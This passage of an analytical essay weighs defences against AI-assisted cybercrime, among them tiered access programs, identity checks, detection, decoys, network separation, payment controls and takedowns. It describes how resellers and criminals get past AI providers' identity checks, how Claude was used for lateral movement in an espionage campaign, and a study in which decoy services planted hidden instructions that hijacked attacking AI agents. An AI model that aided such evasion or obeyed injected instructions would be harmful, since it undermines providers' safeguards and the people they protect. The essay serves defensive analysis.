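| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Most users per organization | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Individuals and organizations | No default limit | Two days |
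| Red Team Access | Developing exploits, authorized test attacks | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must also give a legal name, an address and a registration number. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access but lacks the usual industry credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference.

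An attacker could forge some of this, but can't backdate a company's entry in a public register. An attacker who loses this kind of access and has no second company ready may have to wait a year, buy an existing firm or break into one. In the die example, waiting three periods for a replacement hurt the attacker much more than the replacement's price did.

The program also limits what a thief can do with a stolen API key. Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026, it will allow no API keys. Anthropic normally keeps members' data to look for misuse. It still forbids some activities, such as extortion, in every tier.

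OpenAI's Daybreak scheme has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for work such as developing exploits. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that a company called Persona checks individual applicants' government ID and other signs of trustworthiness, such as the condition of their device. Individual members also need a physical security key to log in. The key holds a secret that is hard to copy, so a member who sells access can't simply send the buyer the login. The member could still log in and pass on the buyer's requests.

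Passing an ID check alone doesn't give someone access to much of the most dangerous help. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test with advanced requests, such as building exploit chains and getting around logins. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol model completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. Individuals can't apply for Red access, so a criminal who passed the ID check with a borrowed passport would gain very little on requests like these.

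OpenAI designed the test, which covers only the most advanced work. Blue also removes filters that block less extreme requests, and those requests might be all some attackers need. Neither company seems to publish how many attackers it has turned away or mistakenly approved.

### What does a borrowed identity cost?

Without such figures, the best evidence is what criminals charge. According to Biometric Update, a stolen identity with an ID scan and a selfie typically sells for $45–100 if the victim is American and $30–35 if British. Cryptocurrency accounts that have already passed an identity check start at around $200. The difference of at least $100 roughly indicates the cost of passing the check, although the price also includes the seller's profit and the value of the account.

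A $200 account would be too expensive for the fraudster from the earlier example, but it would hardly deter someone who spends about $2,000 in model costs on each Windows exploit. At these prices, identity checks mainly stop people who misuse AI for small gains.

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes how resellers get around stricter checks. Chinese developers buy access to Claude through "transfer stations", servers abroad that forward their requests to Anthropic, sometimes for a tenth of the official price. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. Suppliers can try to fake these with AI or recruit real people to complete the check. Qian reports that agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to find willing people. In an earlier black market for accounts at the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, iris scans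 sold for under $30.

Part of this account comes from informal conversations, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. But it shows a weakness in banning people. The ban falls on the person who lent their face, while the reseller recruits somebody else. Qian says suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours of a ban.

Criminals can also attack the face check. Biometric Update describes tools sold on Telegram that replace a phone's camera image with stolen or AI-generated video. Their success rate is hard to measure because the companies they fool may never notice. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) warns that face-swapping already lets fraudsters open accounts and take out loans under false identities. The face check could get easier to beat as AI improves, unlike the requirement for a year-old company. Criminals can also avoid both checks by buying accounts that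 someone else has already verified, according to DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers*.

### Who bears the cost of identity checks?

Honest users spend time photographing a passport, and some can't get the access they need. Independent researchers can't apply for either company's exploit-development tier, however skilled they are. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

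In August 2026 some verified Blue users lost access. OpenAI said it had removed them while fixing a technical issue in its verification process. It apologized for its error but made them apply again. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reports losing access after more than a month, reapplying as instructed and failing the check. Support reportedly told the user that it couldn't restore the earlier approval. A security team that relies on such access could lose it in the middle of an attack.

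Identity checks also create collections of documents for criminals to steal. In 2025 hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of the chat service Discord from an outside contractor (Gioino, 2026, *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*). Thefts like this can supply the identity packs that criminals use to pass other companies' checks, and victims can't replace their faces as they would a stolen password.

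Gioino also reports on Persona, the company that checks IDs for OpenAI. In February 2026 researchers found nearly 2,500 of its files openly accessible online. The files described 269 possible checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news that links a person to terrorism or espionage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the files were only a readable version of code already on users' devices, and that clients choose which checks they need. The files don't seem to have exposed anyone's documents, but an applicant might reasonably want to know which of the 269 checks apply to them.

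### Checks by cloud providers

Someone banned by every AI company can still rent a server and run an open-weight model. Cloud providers could make this harder by checking their customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, still listed this as a proposal in March 2025.

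The law firm Fenwick warned that the checks could be burdensome. Slack, Duffy and colleagues note in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the proposal also covered proxy services and companies that help deliver websites. Attackers use proxies, but so do many honest businesses, and each would have to go through the checks.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant instead to stop people from getting around export restrictions by using chips remotely, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule requires a license to supply advanced chips for data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered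 in China and some other countries.

The rule applies above a threshold equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so it could affect a company that trains large models. Someone who rents one server with eight of these chips to run a hacking agent would be at about 1% of the threshold.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using business registers and annual reports to check what large customers say they do. It presents this as one layer of enforcement "rather than a primary safeguard against the most determined adversaries". Checks on small customers would catch more hackers but also affect far more honest people, and attackers could still use stolen cloud accounts or their own hardware.

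### Behavior that attackers find hard to change

Defenders can also detect attackers by their behavior, without knowing who they are. An AI company, for example, can look for many accounts that act as one. In the distillation campaigns, Anthropic saw variations of the same prompt arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. Each prompt looked harmless on its own. Switching to new accounts wouldn't have hidden the pattern, because copying a model requires asking it for a lot of similar material.

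Attackers can hide a campaign by mixing in other traffic, though. Anthropic found Moonshot's campaign harder to recognize because it used several types of account. Anthropic doesn't report how often its methods miss these campaigns or flag honest customers, such as a company that sends thousands of similar documents for analysis.

An intruder in a victim's network usually has to move from the first computer to others with more valuable data, which security teams call lateral movement. The intruder must log in somewhere, whether a person or an AI wrote the malware.

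Among the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, the 54 that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. No other technique distinguished high-risk users as clearly. But an AI company that looked only for lateral movement would have missed the other 778 accounts. Anthropic had also already banned everyone in the sample, so the comparison can't show how many honest users this signal would flag.

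Error rates are better for detection inside companies. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) tested a system that connects logins into paths and looks for those on which someone switches to another person's login details or reaches a machine they normally couldn't. In 15 months of records from the file-storage company Dropbox, with more than 780 million internal logins, the system detected 94.5% of over 300 attack scenarios, nearly all of them simulated, and produced fewer than nine alerts a day.

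### When almost every alarm is false

Nine alerts a day is few for a company with about 1.7 million daily logins, roughly five alerts per million. But if real attacks are rare, nearly every alert will still be false.

Suppose the company suffers one such attack a year, Hopper has a 94.5% chance of detecting it, and there are nine false alerts a day, or 3,285 a year. Then:

chance that an alert is real = 0.945 / (0.945 + 3,285) ≈ 0.03%

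That is about one in 3,500. If Hopper caught every attack, the chance would rise only to about one in 3,300, while cutting false alerts by 90% would raise it to about one in 350. When attacks are this rare, reducing false alerts helps much more than improving detection.

An alert can be worth checking even if it is probably false. At ten minutes each, checking nine a day takes an hour and a half, which is worthwhile for a good chance of catching a serious intruder. Speed is the larger problem. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker's fastest takeover of a whole network took five minutes, so an analyst who reads the alerts later in the day may be too late. The company could block suspicious logins automatically, but it would then interrupt honest employees about 3,500 times for every attacker it stopped.

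Attackers can also try to blend in by moving only along routes that the stolen account's owner normally uses, which leaves Hopper little to detect. Keeping to those routes may slow them down or keep them away from the data they want. An AI agent can learn what activity is normal on a network, but it first has to explore the network, and it may be detected while it does.

### Decoys

A decoy produces far fewer false alarms because honest people have no reason to use it. It may be a fake server, a fake document or a fake password saved where an intruder would look. When somebody logs in with the fake password, the company has good reason to block them at once.

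Suppose a network has 80 real computers and 20 decoys that look the same. An intruder who picks five machines at random has a 32% chance of avoiding every decoy:

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

After ten machines the chance is about 10%. A new exploit doesn't improve these odds, because the danger comes from choosing the wrong machine. AI agents that test everything they find may be especially exposed. The PaperCut attacker collected login details from 280 servers, and a few fake logins among them could have raised an alarm as soon as the agents tried them.

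*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) describes the largest experiment with human attackers, in which more than 130 professional security testers attacked a practice network. Some testers faced decoys and some did not, and the researchers warned some in each group that there might be deception. The combination of decoys and a warning hindered the testers most. So a company may not need to hide the fact that it uses decoys, as long as attackers can't tell which machines are decoys. The testers had no real data to steal and didn't risk arrest, though, so criminals might react differently.

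Decoys can also exploit the weaknesses of AI attackers. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) tested fake vulnerable services with instructions hidden in their replies. When an AI agent attacked one, the instructions either kept it searching through endless fake folders or tricked it into giving the defenders access to the attacker's own machine. This worked more than 95% of the time. But the tested models are now very old, and newer agents may be better at ignoring instructions they find on a target. Breaking into the attacker's machine may also be illegal, especially if the attacker hijacked it from an innocent person.

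Ordinary decoys barely affect honest users, but someone has to maintain them, and the company's own security scans may set them off. Attackers can look for signs that a machine is fake, such as a server with no normal traffic. AI could help them spot these signs, but it could also help defenders fill the server with believable files and activity. Decoys are least effective against intruders who already know what they want, because those intruders don't need to explore.

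### Making a break-in worth less

Defenders can also assume that some exploits will work, and limit what an intruder gains from them. Network separation keeps a computer in one part of a network from freely connecting to the rest. Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access they need. Both reduce s, the attacker's gain, however little effort the exploit took.

In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker fully controlled only 12 of the 395 organizations, or 3%. This gives some idea of how much separation can matter, but it doesn't measure how well separation works, because the attacker didn't try equally hard everywhere.

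Suppose, with invented figures, that full control of an organization is worth $10,000 to the attacker and a print server alone is worth $50. The 395 break-ins are then worth about $139,000, of which $120,000 comes from the 12 full takeovers. If half of those 12 organizations had separated their print servers from the rest of their networks, the total would fall to about $79,000, or roughly $200 per break-in. That may still be far more than a break-in costs when AI agents do the work. Separation would have spared six organizations a full takeover, but the attacker would still have had little reason to stop.

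Intruders usually reach the next part of a network by collecting login details for it. Guru and colleagues describe how Claude did this for GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign. Claude used a flaw in a public web server to pass commands into the victim's internal cloud network, where it found keys and access tokens and used them to reach other systems. A barrier between the web server and the internal network would have helped only if it blocked requests from the server. The stolen keys would have been less useful if each had opened only one system.

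This inconveniences honest users every day. Administrators need separate accounts for different jobs, and a program may stop working because it can't reach a server that nobody knew it needed. Companies often respond by adding exceptions, and an AI agent can keep looking for the ones they forgot. Defenders can use AI to search for the same exceptions, and they have an advantage because they can read the network's settings without breaking in.

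### Payments

Many criminals need a way to get paid, and there are far fewer banks than web addresses. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues bought medicines, fake luxury goods and software advertised in spam and recorded which banks handled the payments. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A seller could replace a blocked domain within minutes but could need days or weeks to arrange a new merchant account.

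AI doesn't make banks more willing to take such customers. But the measure works poorly against ransomware gangs, because they take payment in cryptocurrency. Other criminals use somebody else's bank account. According to a UN report cited by SecurityBrief Asia, fraud groups commonly register accounts to "fake, stolen, or borrowed identities". Someone whose identity was stolen may find out only when debt collectors or the police contact them. Stricter checks also lead banks to freeze the accounts of honest customers whose payments look unusual.

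The resellers that supply Claude in China depend on payments too. Qian says customers pay them through WeChat or Alipay, while other suppliers arrange foreign cards to pay Anthropic. American companies can refuse the cards. Blocking the customers' payments would require China's help, and Qian thinks the Chinese government has little interest in stopping its developers from using American models.

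### How long do takedowns last?

Police can seize criminals' websites and servers or arrest the people who run them. The best measurements of these actions' effects are for "booters", websites that flood a target with traffic for a small fee, because researchers can count the attacks without relying on what the police or the criminals say.

In December 2018 an FBI-led operation seized several booters and arrested some of the people behind them. Attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks, according to *Booting the Booters* by Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019). A larger international operation began in December 2022. *Assessing the Aftermath* by Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2025) found that it reduced attacks by 20–40% for at most about six weeks. A second wave of seizures in 2023 had little effect on the number of attacks.

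Takedowns of other criminal services have had similarly mixed results:

| Target | Action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| McColo, a hosting company that served spammers | Its internet providers disconnected it in November 2008 | Spam fell by roughly two-thirds but recovered in about four months |
| Emotet, a network of infected computers | Police in several countries seized its servers in January 2021 | It returned after about ten months |
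| LockBit, a ransomware group | Police seized its websites in February 2024 | It had a new site within a week |
| BreachForums, a market for stolen data | The FBI seized it in May 2024 | It was back in about two weeks |

A criminal service can return quickly without recovering its business. Over half of the booters seized in the first wave of the later operation came back, after a median of one day, but their new addresses had 80–90% fewer visitors. The UK's National Crime Agency said LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain fell by 73% in the months after the seizure, although some of the group's partners may have moved to other gangs. Customers have to find the new site and decide whether to trust it, since the police might be running it.

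AI can help a criminal rebuild a website, but that often took only a day even without AI. It does less to restore customers' trust or get a partner out of prison. However, if a takedown suppresses attacks for six weeks, the police would need to repeat it almost nine times a year to keep attacks down, and each operation may take months to prepare.

Arrests don't reliably discourage other people. Collier and colleagues found that widely reported court cases had no consistent effect. Advertising was cheaper and looked more promising. From late 2017 to mid-2018, British police bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while those on American targets kept rising. Many booter customers were young people who may not have known they were committing a crime, so the same warning would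 probably do little to discourage a professional ransomware gang.
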